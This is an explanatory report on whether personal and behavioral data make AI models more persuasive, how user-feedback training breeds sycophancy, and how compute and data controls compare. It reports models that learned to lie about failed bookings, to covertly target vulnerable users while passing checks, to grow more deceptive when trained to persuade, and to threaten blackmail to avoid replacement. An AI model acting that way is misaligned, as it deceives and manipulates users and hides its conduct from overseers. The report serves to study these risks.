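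Participants whose circumstances the AI had used felt more influenced, but didn't rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Asking users whether they trust a personalized assistant may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it is influencing them.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 407 people read about a fictional flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant was less persuasive when it used analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, lowering confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than a plain assistant did. A warm tone with praise and emojis made it less persuasive by a similar amount. An assistant that used both the analogies and the warm tone was about as persuasive as the plain one. The assistant's style did not detectably change how many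 people rejected the budget. In each group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the data was relevant to the decision in one experiment and not in the other. A person's income and age are reasons to prefer one investment over another, so an argument that uses them is better for that person. An interest in gardening has no bearing on flood risk. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the case, because they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Relevance would also help explain the small effect in politics, where a person's age and gender have little bearing on whether a policy is good. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

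If it is right, the experiments on politics would be weak evidence about how much live behavioral data could help a model sell something. A record of someone's spending is relevant to almost any decision about money, and a record of their movements is relevant to where they might shop or live. Participants also had no settled opinion on stock rankings or flood budgets, which probably made them easier to persuade.

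### Longer contact and live signals

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and used a profile that the participant had just filled in. A few went further.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's had a portrait of the user drawn from a long survey about their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. A control group's chatbot kept no memory between days.

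Participants noticed the personalization, but it mostly made no difference. As the days passed, they felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, whether or not it had information about them. In a test at the end, those with personalized chatbots were no more willing than the others to accept impossible suggestions. On the first day, they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the group with memory and 0.41 in the group with the survey. The gap then narrowed, especially for the survey group. A chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the chatbot with memory had nothing stored on the first day, so the instruction to personalize may have caused the gap, rather than the data.

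In exploratory findings, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster among users of the chatbot with memory, and these users accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. If the first finding holds up, personalization might generate the data it depends on, because people would tell more to a chatbot that remembers what they said.

The trial measured closeness, disclosure and willingness to take advice, not whether people moved toward a position someone else had chosen. Akbulut and colleagues also designed it to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the 0.43 percentage points found in the political experiment.

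In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a live stream. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot that opposed opinions they had chosen themselves. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. Nobody told the participants about this before the first two conversations.

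When participants didn't know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with it than without it on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, sensing was associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position, which is about 9.5% of the scale's range and roughly twenty times the effect of personalization in the political experiment. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions weakened.

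An effect this large deserves some suspicion. With 24 participants, the confidence interval for the shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or about 1% to 18% of the range. More importantly, only the chatbot with sensing was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been enough to make it more persuasive. A better test would give the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, that would mean the person's live data had contributed nothing.

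The experiment that came closest to using people's ordinary behavior took place on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that a separate language model read each poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

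Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, which posters give to comments that change their view. Comments that used the guessed traits did better than generic comments or comments from a model trained on the forum's style, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Reddit learned of the experiment only afterwards and responded with legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers dropped the study.

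The experiment shows that a model can build a profile from public posts without asking anyone for information, and that real users sometimes change their minds in response to arguments that draw on it. But it is poor evidence of how much the profile helped. Ranking first out of three doesn't show the size of the lead, the invented identities may have accounted for some of the persuasion, and people on that forum have asked for someone to change their mind. The profile was also thin, because the model reduced a person's whole posting history to five traits, most of which a survey could have supplied.

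### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given a model months of someone's clicks, purchases, locations and messages and measured how much more persuasive it became. Most experiments have used a short survey, a topic the researchers chose, and a single conversation or advertisement. The largest experiment also used models that were at the frontier in May 2025, and later models may be better at using data about a person.

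This gap probably makes the effect of live behavioral data look smaller than it is. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) make a similar point about their earlier experiment, in which demographic data did not make political messages more persuasive. They thought this result might be a lower bound and expected that other methods might find an effect. Teeny and Matz think that demographics are the wrong data and that personality or moral values would work better. Behavioral records might reveal both a person's personality and their moral values.

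A bigger reason to expect an underestimate is that experiments remove most of the choices that behavioral data can inform. The researchers decide who takes part, when, and what the conversation is about. An agent with access to someone's accounts could decide all of this itself. In the case of the woman who bought a television, it might notice that she is short of money, wait until the evening, and then suggest a loan. The timing could make the suggestion work even if the wording were no better than a generic one. Meta's agent Muse already keeps notes on when its users respond to nudges. An experiment that compares two versions of a message at a fixed time can't detect the advantage of choosing the right moment.

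Live data may also help a model keep people talking. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants had volunteered for a survey, and that it's unclear whether people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot in everyday life. If the main limit on persuasion is how long people pay attention, data that helps a model hold someone's attention could matter more than data that improves its arguments.

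In other ways, these studies may overstate how much personal data helps. Participants in most of them supplied their own details, which were presumably accurate. A model working from clicks and purchases has to guess, and the donation experiment suggests that a wrong guess can be worse than none. People may also react badly to a chatbot that uses information they never gave it, as they perhaps did on the first day of the DeepMind trial. The studies with the largest effects also tend to be small or to rely on ratings of persuasiveness, which can rise even when opinions don't change. One of Wei's participants, for example, thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but didn't change their mind.

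For a single political argument, correcting these errors is unlikely to turn the effect of 0.43 percentage points into a large one, because the experiment was very large and three different methods gave similar results. Taking away a short profile would hardly make a model less persuasive if it can still read what the person types. For financial decisions, and for agents that interact with someone for months, there is too little evidence to estimate the effect, which could be several times larger.

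A company that runs such an agent could find out by asking several thousand users for permission, switching off the agent's access to their accounts for a random half, and comparing what the two groups buy and believe after six months. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to do the same.

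## What can a model learn about people in general from the behavior of others?

A model can learn a good deal about how to influence someone from the way other people react, so withholding one person's data may not protect that person much. If thousands of shoppers buy when a chatbot tells them an offer ends tonight, the chatbot can try the same line on a woman who has never shared any data. The reward model in the largest persuasion experiment likewise learned from other people's conversations. Keeping her data private still hides whatever is peculiar to her, but this protects her less the more she has in common with the people who do share.

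### From a reaction to a changed model

Training on user feedback is the most direct way for a model to learn from people's reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns reward signals into changes in a model. With users' reactions as one of the signals, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A user reads a reply and reacts, for example with a thumbs-up.
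2. The developer turns such reactions into a score and combines it with other scores, such as whether a reply is correct and safe. Each score has a weight.
3. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring replies less likely.
4. The developer releases the new version, and people's reactions to it can feed the next round.

Training strengthens a model's tendency to give a certain kind of reply in a certain kind of conversation, without needing to store a file on anyone. That tendency then affects anyone who starts a similar conversation.

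Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop on a small Llama model that had already been through safety training, with other language models playing the users. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

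The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. It identified them from cues in their background, such as a hint that they were gullible, and the result held even when the background didn't mention gullibility. Every conversation began from a different background, so the model must have learned to recognize a type of person rather than particular individuals.

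Countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual in the model that targeted the 2%.

No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can find a small vulnerable group if the group rewards bad behavior, but it can't show how often real users reward it. It also suggests a narrower data control than cutting off all feedback. The researchers point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. Removing users' backgrounds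 from feedback data might similarly prevent targeting, though the model could still learn tricks that work on nearly everyone.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

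The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This diagnosis is plausible but not experimentally established, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Users' reactions also failed as a safeguard. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI sided with the users and released it fully. User feedback then helped reveal the problem within two days. A rule against using live reactions might have prevented the mistake, but OpenAI would probably have discovered it later if it couldn't see those reactions at all.

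Flattery can affect what people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. It also reports that even brief conversations with sycophantic models made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

### How much comes from feedback?

Most sycophancy probably has other sources. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every stage of training. One stage teaches a model to imitate example answers, and the next teaches it to favor answers that people or other judges prefer. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after the preference stage. Preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

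The biggest later jump was in OLMo 3, a model whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. However, the preference training of all three models used fixed datasets, and a stream of reactions from live users may have a different effect.

There is some evidence that a model trained on live users' preferences would learn to agree with people when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined which answers people preferred in three datasets. For each dataset, it took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, so people favored agreement only slightly.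 But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Of the people in the three datasets, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like a chatbot's live users, and they favored this kind of agreement the most.

A developer may not need real people at all. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users:

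| Aim | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | +4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Engagement | +7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. If simulated audiences are good enough, a developer could train a persuasive model without live data. But the team behind Cursor's coding model found users hard to simulate, and tactics that persuade a simulated voter may fail on a real one.

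Learning from recorded reactions doesn't always help a persuader either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 people read political texts. Training a model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on their attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded earlier readers more than the other, added only 0.03. The pairs came from one small dataset, so the result is weak evidence about what a company could gain from billions of reactions.

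### When data helps users and when it harms them

A company that knows how people react can use this to serve them or to exploit them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when each is profitable. A platform offers a user one product at a time, and each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Users normally learn that a product is bad through bad news, which arrives at a rate γ. But some bad products are "glossy" and show no sign of being bad until the gloss wears off, at a rate ρ. Examples are a mobile game that lets new players win easily and a credit card whose costs come later.

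The platform and the user both know that glossy products exist, how likely each product is to be good, and whether bad news has arrived. Without data on other users, neither knows which products are glossy. With that data, the platform knows which ones are, because it has seen how similar people reacted. The user doesn't realize the platform knows this, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer her.

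The platform charges the buyer exactly what she expects the product to be worth, which is her estimate of the chance that it is good. Her estimate rises as long as no bad news arrives, and the price rises with it. Without the extra data, the platform offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives, then the next one, and she breaks even on average.

Suppose she thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good, and 40% of bad products are glossy. She will pay 0.50. If the platform knows the product isn't glossy, the chance that it's good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%, so she gets a bargain. If the platform knows the product is glossy, she pays 0.50 for something worth nothing.

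The platform chooses which kind of product to offer based on how long gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a glossy product soon disappoints the buyer and stops earning money, so the platform earns more by steering her to ordinary products, and more data helps her. If gloss lasts a long time, more data harms her, because the glossy product is the safer source of income for the platform. She will keep paying more and more for it, while an ordinary product might produce bad news tomorrow.

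More products can increase the harm by giving the platform more chances to find a glossy one. In the example, each product has a 20% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 36% with two products and 89% with ten. If gloss is nearly permanent and she rates all the products about equally, the platform will offer her a glossy one whenever it has one, and she won't benefit from any good products among the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the result only under conditions like these.

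The model's weakest assumption is probably that the user is naive. If she treated every departure from her favorite product as a trick, the platform couldn't exploit what it knows. Real users are presumably somewhere between naive and that suspicious. The model also leaves out their option to switch to a competitor.

Because the harmful information comes from other people, opting out would protect the user only if it kept the platform from working out whom she resembles. A data-flow control that limited everyone's data would protect her from a subscription whose costs appear after a year, but it would also make it harder for the platform to steer her away from a toaster that breaks within a week. In their Brookings Institution summary of *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the economists doubt that regulators could design good rules without access to the platform's own detailed information.

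### How much do strangers reveal?

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) defines the information leaked about a person as how much shared data reduces a platform's average squared error in guessing one of her traits. Other people's data can leak information about her whenever their traits are correlated with hers. Economists call this a data externality because the people who share their data don't bear the harm to her.

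Suppose the trait is how easily someone gives in to a sales deadline. It has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two people in a group. Each person's record shows the trait plus random noise that also has a variance of 1. If *k* people in the group share their records and another person doesn't share hers, the best guess about her trait uses the average of their records. That average has a variance of (*k* + 3)/(2*k*) and a covariance of 0.5 with her trait. The leaked information is the squared covariance divided by the variance, or *k*/(2(*k* + 3)).

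| Others who share | Leaked if she withholds | Leaked if she shares too | Saved by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.533 | 0.408 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.619 | 0.234 |
| 100 | 0.485 | 0.660 | 0.175 |

The records of a hundred strangers reveal almost as much about a person as her own record would alone. Withholding her record still helps, but only about a third as much as it would if nobody else shared theirs. Even if she persuaded 90 of the 100 to stop sharing, the amount revealed about her would fall by only about a fifth. This is a problem for any law that relies on each person's consent.

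When other people share their data, it affects the price a person will accept for her own. In an example where 100 others share, she would sell her record for about a third of what she would otherwise ask, because she has less privacy left to protect. Someone who sells data at a low price may therefore still value privacy a great deal.

These figures depend heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a hundred strangers would leak only 0.084, and no number of them could leak more than 0.1, because strangers can reveal only what she has in common with them. Whether individual privacy protects people from manipulation therefore depends on how similar their weaknesses are, and nobody seems to have measured that similarity directly.

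Being predictable can help a person as well as hurt her. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026), an insurer charges a customer 3 if it thinks the chance she would pay that much is above one third, and 1 otherwise. Her price rises from 1 to 3 if a stranger's record raises the insurer's estimate from 30% to 40%, and falls from 3 to 1 if the record lowers it from 40% to 30%.

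Acemoglu and colleagues suggest having an intermediary remove the part of each record that is correlated with other people before passing it on. This might work for a shop that wants to know about its own customers. For a developer training a general model, that correlated part is probably most of what makes the data useful, so removing it would be close to a ban.

### Models built to predict people

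Models that predict human behavior give a rough idea of how much people have in common. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a Llama model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It outperformed existing psychological models at predicting the choices of participants left out of its training data. However, most of these choices came from simple laboratory tasks, and the ability to predict which button someone will press falls far short of the ability to change their mind.

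*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) started from individuals instead. Researchers held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. It matched their answers to a major social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. When the model had only demographic facts about each person, the figure was about 71%. The interviews helped, but a short description and the model's general knowledge accounted for most of the accuracy. A survey also measures what people say, which can be quite different from what they do.

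Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, had models predict which comments would change a poster's mind on r/changemyview, the forum from the Zurich experiment. They trained one system on some users' past changes of mind to learn which parts of a person's posting history matter for this prediction, then tested it on other users.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the profiles raised the F1 score, which balances missed successes against false alarms, from 33% to 47%. AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, rose less, from 0.654 to 0.683. The model achieved about five sixths of its advantage over guessing on this measure without any information about the person beyond the post. With GPT-4o mini, the profiles slightly lowered the AUROC.

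General knowledge about people seems to matter more than a person's own history for predicting persuasion, at least on this forum, although neither predicts it well. Data about other people also made each person's history more useful, because the system had learned from that data what to look for. A control that covered only individual histories would not remove that knowledge.

### Banning behavioral science from training data

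If the danger is what a model knows about people in general, one response is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany proposes banning research in behavioral economics and neuroscience from training data, including work on loss aversion, anchoring, herd behavior and the effects of time pressure. He argues that people can talk a model out of its safeguards, whereas a developer can check a dataset before training. Developers would have to document their filtering and disclose random samples of their data, and governments could pay hackers to find banned knowledge in finished models. He would allow exceptions for some medical and educational systems.

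This would restrict a fixed body of published work rather than live data. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that it is technically possible to keep a model from learning a subject without obvious damage to its other abilities. A filtered model might be worse at designing an advertising campaign around a named bias, but a user could make up for this by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt.

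People know a lot about influencing each other without having studied it, and the filter would miss most of that knowledge. Loss aversion is a research finding, but it is also why advertisers tell people not to miss out. Advertisements, novels and Reddit posts about family quarrels would all remain in the data. Skladany opens with an Anthropic simulation in which chatbots threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced, but a model could learn blackmail from many crime stories.

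Reactions would remain too. The chatbot in the booking experiment began to lie because lying earned better feedback, and the platform in the economists' model needs only data on which products appealed to similar users. Neither needs a theory of why people behave as they do. Williams and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to manipulate people without psychology research, since the Llama model had presumably been trained on plenty of it. A proper test would filter that research out of the training data, train the model on user feedback, and check whether it still learned to manipulate people. Nobody seems to have done this.

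Skladany concedes that AI might discover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks developers should still remove what research on those weaknesses they can. The drawback is that the same research also helps people defend themselves. A model that had never encountered it would be less able to explain to a shopper why the countdown on a sales page makes her want to hurry.

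## What do compute controls do, and why is data harder to control than chips?

Compute controls limit who can get large numbers of advanced chips and impose duties on developers who use a lot of computing power. Governments can enforce them fairly well because chips are scarce physical objects that only a few companies can make. Data is harder to control because anyone can copy a file. But compute controls are an imprecise way to limit manipulation, because a model small enough to run on one chip can already persuade people about as well as some much larger ones.

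### The main compute controls

The United States has required licenses for selling certain advanced chips to China since 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In November 2023 the government extended this requirement to sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and in May 2026 it reminded exporters that the extension still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government.

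A month later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to American customers. Buyers must also keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

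Remote use had been a large gap in chip controls because a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that gap. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

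Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

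The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters now also need licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers chips sent there too likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The industry does much of the enforcement, since exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must investigate who owns their customers.

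A training threshold instead attaches duties to a model once its developer has used a certain amount of computing power to train it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is in force, and its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, as the British defense think tank RUSI explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure.

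A regulator needs some way to check what developers report. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, keep records, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Export rules now require similar checks for Chinese customers, but a general requirement is still only a proposal.

On-chip checks would build monitoring into the hardware, for example by having a chip confirm its location or report what kind of work it is doing. They would fill a gap described in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024), which reported that there was no reliable way to monitor how chips were used once they were in a data center. US export rules rely on licenses and customer checks rather than on-chip checks.

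### Restricting a model instead of its chips

In June 2026 the US government used export law to limit access to two finished models, without affecting anyone's chips.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

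The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and replied that the technique uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement (Cyber Security News, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit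 its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A government can therefore shut off a model within hours, even long after it was trained, if the model runs only on its developer's servers. The same order would have done little against an open-weight model, because people would already have had copies. The order also showed other countries that they could lose access to an American model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen the push for home-grown models and make open-weight models more attractive, including Chinese ones such as Qwen, which Singapore's national program already builds on.

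### Why data is harder to withhold

Hausenloy and colleagues want governments to use data to keep frontier models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons. A limit on chips restricts everything a developer might do with them, whereas removing dangerous material from the training data could address the cause of one particular danger. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of public training text between 2026 and 2032, which would make control of the remaining data more important.

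They are frank about the obstacles. Many people can use the same data at once, which economists call being non-rival. It is hard to keep from people once it is online. It copies at almost no cost, it is easy to hide, and developers can increasingly generate it themselves. Their paper is mostly about datasets that a developer collects and then trains on, so applying these properties to a live stream is an inference:

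| Property | Advanced chips | Saved dataset | Live stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many can use it at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to withhold | No | Yes, once it is public | Only if many companies have the same records |
| Copies freely | No | Yes | Past records only |
| Easy to hide | Not in large numbers | Yes | Less so, because it needs a lasting connection |
| Can be synthesized | No | Often | General patterns, but not someone's latest actions |

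A live data stream avoids some of these problems because nobody can copy a record that doesn't exist yet. A shop can refuse to tell a developer what the woman who bought a television buys next week. But her bank and her email provider may also record that purchase, so the shop's refusal works only if they refuse too.

Behavioral data is hard for an inspector to detect by its volume. If a tracking company records the locations of a million people a hundred times a day, at 50 bytes per record, it collects 5 gigabytes a day. A year of this data would fit on a portable hard drive. A live stream is easier to notice because the recipient has to keep an account, a contract or a device at the source, and the source's operator can look for it.

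Synthetic data can replace some data streams but not others. El and Zou used simulated customers and voters to train models that were more persuasive, at least to other simulated people. But a simulation can't supply current facts about a real user, such as whether they got paid this morning. Synthetic data is also hard to control. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model without safeguards, such as a company's early internal version, could generate the material that a rule had kept out of another model's training data.

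They propose five main remedies, some of which suit a live stream better than others. One is the canary token, a random string that a data owner hides in a document and registers with a regulator, so that developers can scan for it and exclude the document. A platform might do something similar by inventing a few customers and later checking whether a model can produce information about them. Another remedy is to require data sellers to verify who is buying and tell the government. Both could work on a stream. Security requirements for stored datasets would help less, because they protect only what a company has already collected.

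The other two remedies would have developers filter harmful content out of their training data and disclose their datasets to an auditor. Filtering is awkward for behavioral data because a click or a purchase isn't harmful in itself. Auditors would struggle to keep up. Cursor retrains its coding model on user reactions about every five hours, so an auditor who took a week to read one batch would be more than thirty versions behind.

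### Five tests for any control

The differences between chips and data suggest five questions to ask about any control:

1. Can anyone detect the use that the control forbids?
2. Can someone refuse access?
3. How few gatekeepers are there?
4. Does the control still have an effect after training?
5. Does it reduce the feared capability without hitting much else?

Data is easy to hide, so detection matters. It is also hard to withhold, because every company that holds a copy has to refuse to supply it. The number of gatekeepers therefore matters more for data than for chips, since data can be copied freely and a single leak gives the buyer everything. Suppose 50 companies hold the same records, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that they all obey is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With three companies, it is about 86%. If 50 chip dealers with equal stocks were just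 as reliable, the ban would still stop 95% of the chips on average.

The question about training is based on the difference between a stock and a flow, because a model keeps what it has learned from a fixed dataset. The last question is needed because a ban on all data centers would do well on the other four. It is also the most important, since how well a government can enforce a control hardly matters if the control doesn't make models less manipulative.

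### How chips do on detection, refusal and gatekeepers

Compute controls do best on these three. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, so other countries can detect it, though they warn that this could change. ABC News notes that only a few companies can make the chips, and a chip that goes to a buyer in Texas isn't available to a buyer in Shanghai.

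Smuggling is still a serious problem. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of their evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. The figures differ partly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. If a server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they were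 AI servers.

The trade figures are good evidence that expensive AI servers reached China through other countries. They are weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which comes from data that the analysts' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers. Licensed H200 sales might also explain some of the 2026 trade. Congress still takes the problem seriously. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling on December 3, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

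Even a million smuggled chips wouldn't make the controls useless, because smugglers charge more and deliver less reliably than Nvidia does. Each smuggled chip also supplies only one buyer, whereas any number of developers could use a smuggled database.

Export controls also depend on the government being willing to refuse licenses. Its policy on the H200 chip went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review within weeks of a presidential announcement. Some ways around the controls are also legal. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

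### What happens after training

Training thresholds do little to limit what people do with a finished model. Ansari lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a very capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use much more computing power when the model answers. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

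The largest persuasion experiment used this last method. The small Llama model matched a version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose each of its replies from 12 or more candidates. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

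Running the model takes even less compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^13 operations. Even if the model writes 12 times as much to choose among its replies, 10^25 operations would be enough for around 10 billion conversations, more than one for every person alive. A limit on chips would have to be extremely strict to prevent use on that scale.

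Some thresholds also missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would not have covered reasoning models, which came later and get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. He would regulate the companies that build frontier models, whatever the size of a particular model.

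Controls on how people run models, such as monitoring requests and verifying which model a server is running, might fill the gap. Ansari examined twenty and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, although companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model.

These controls can also require more behavioral data. Ansari notes that checking each request intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. A government that used this approach against manipulation would ask developers to keep records of the same conversations that a data-flow control would withhold from them.

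### Precision and side effects
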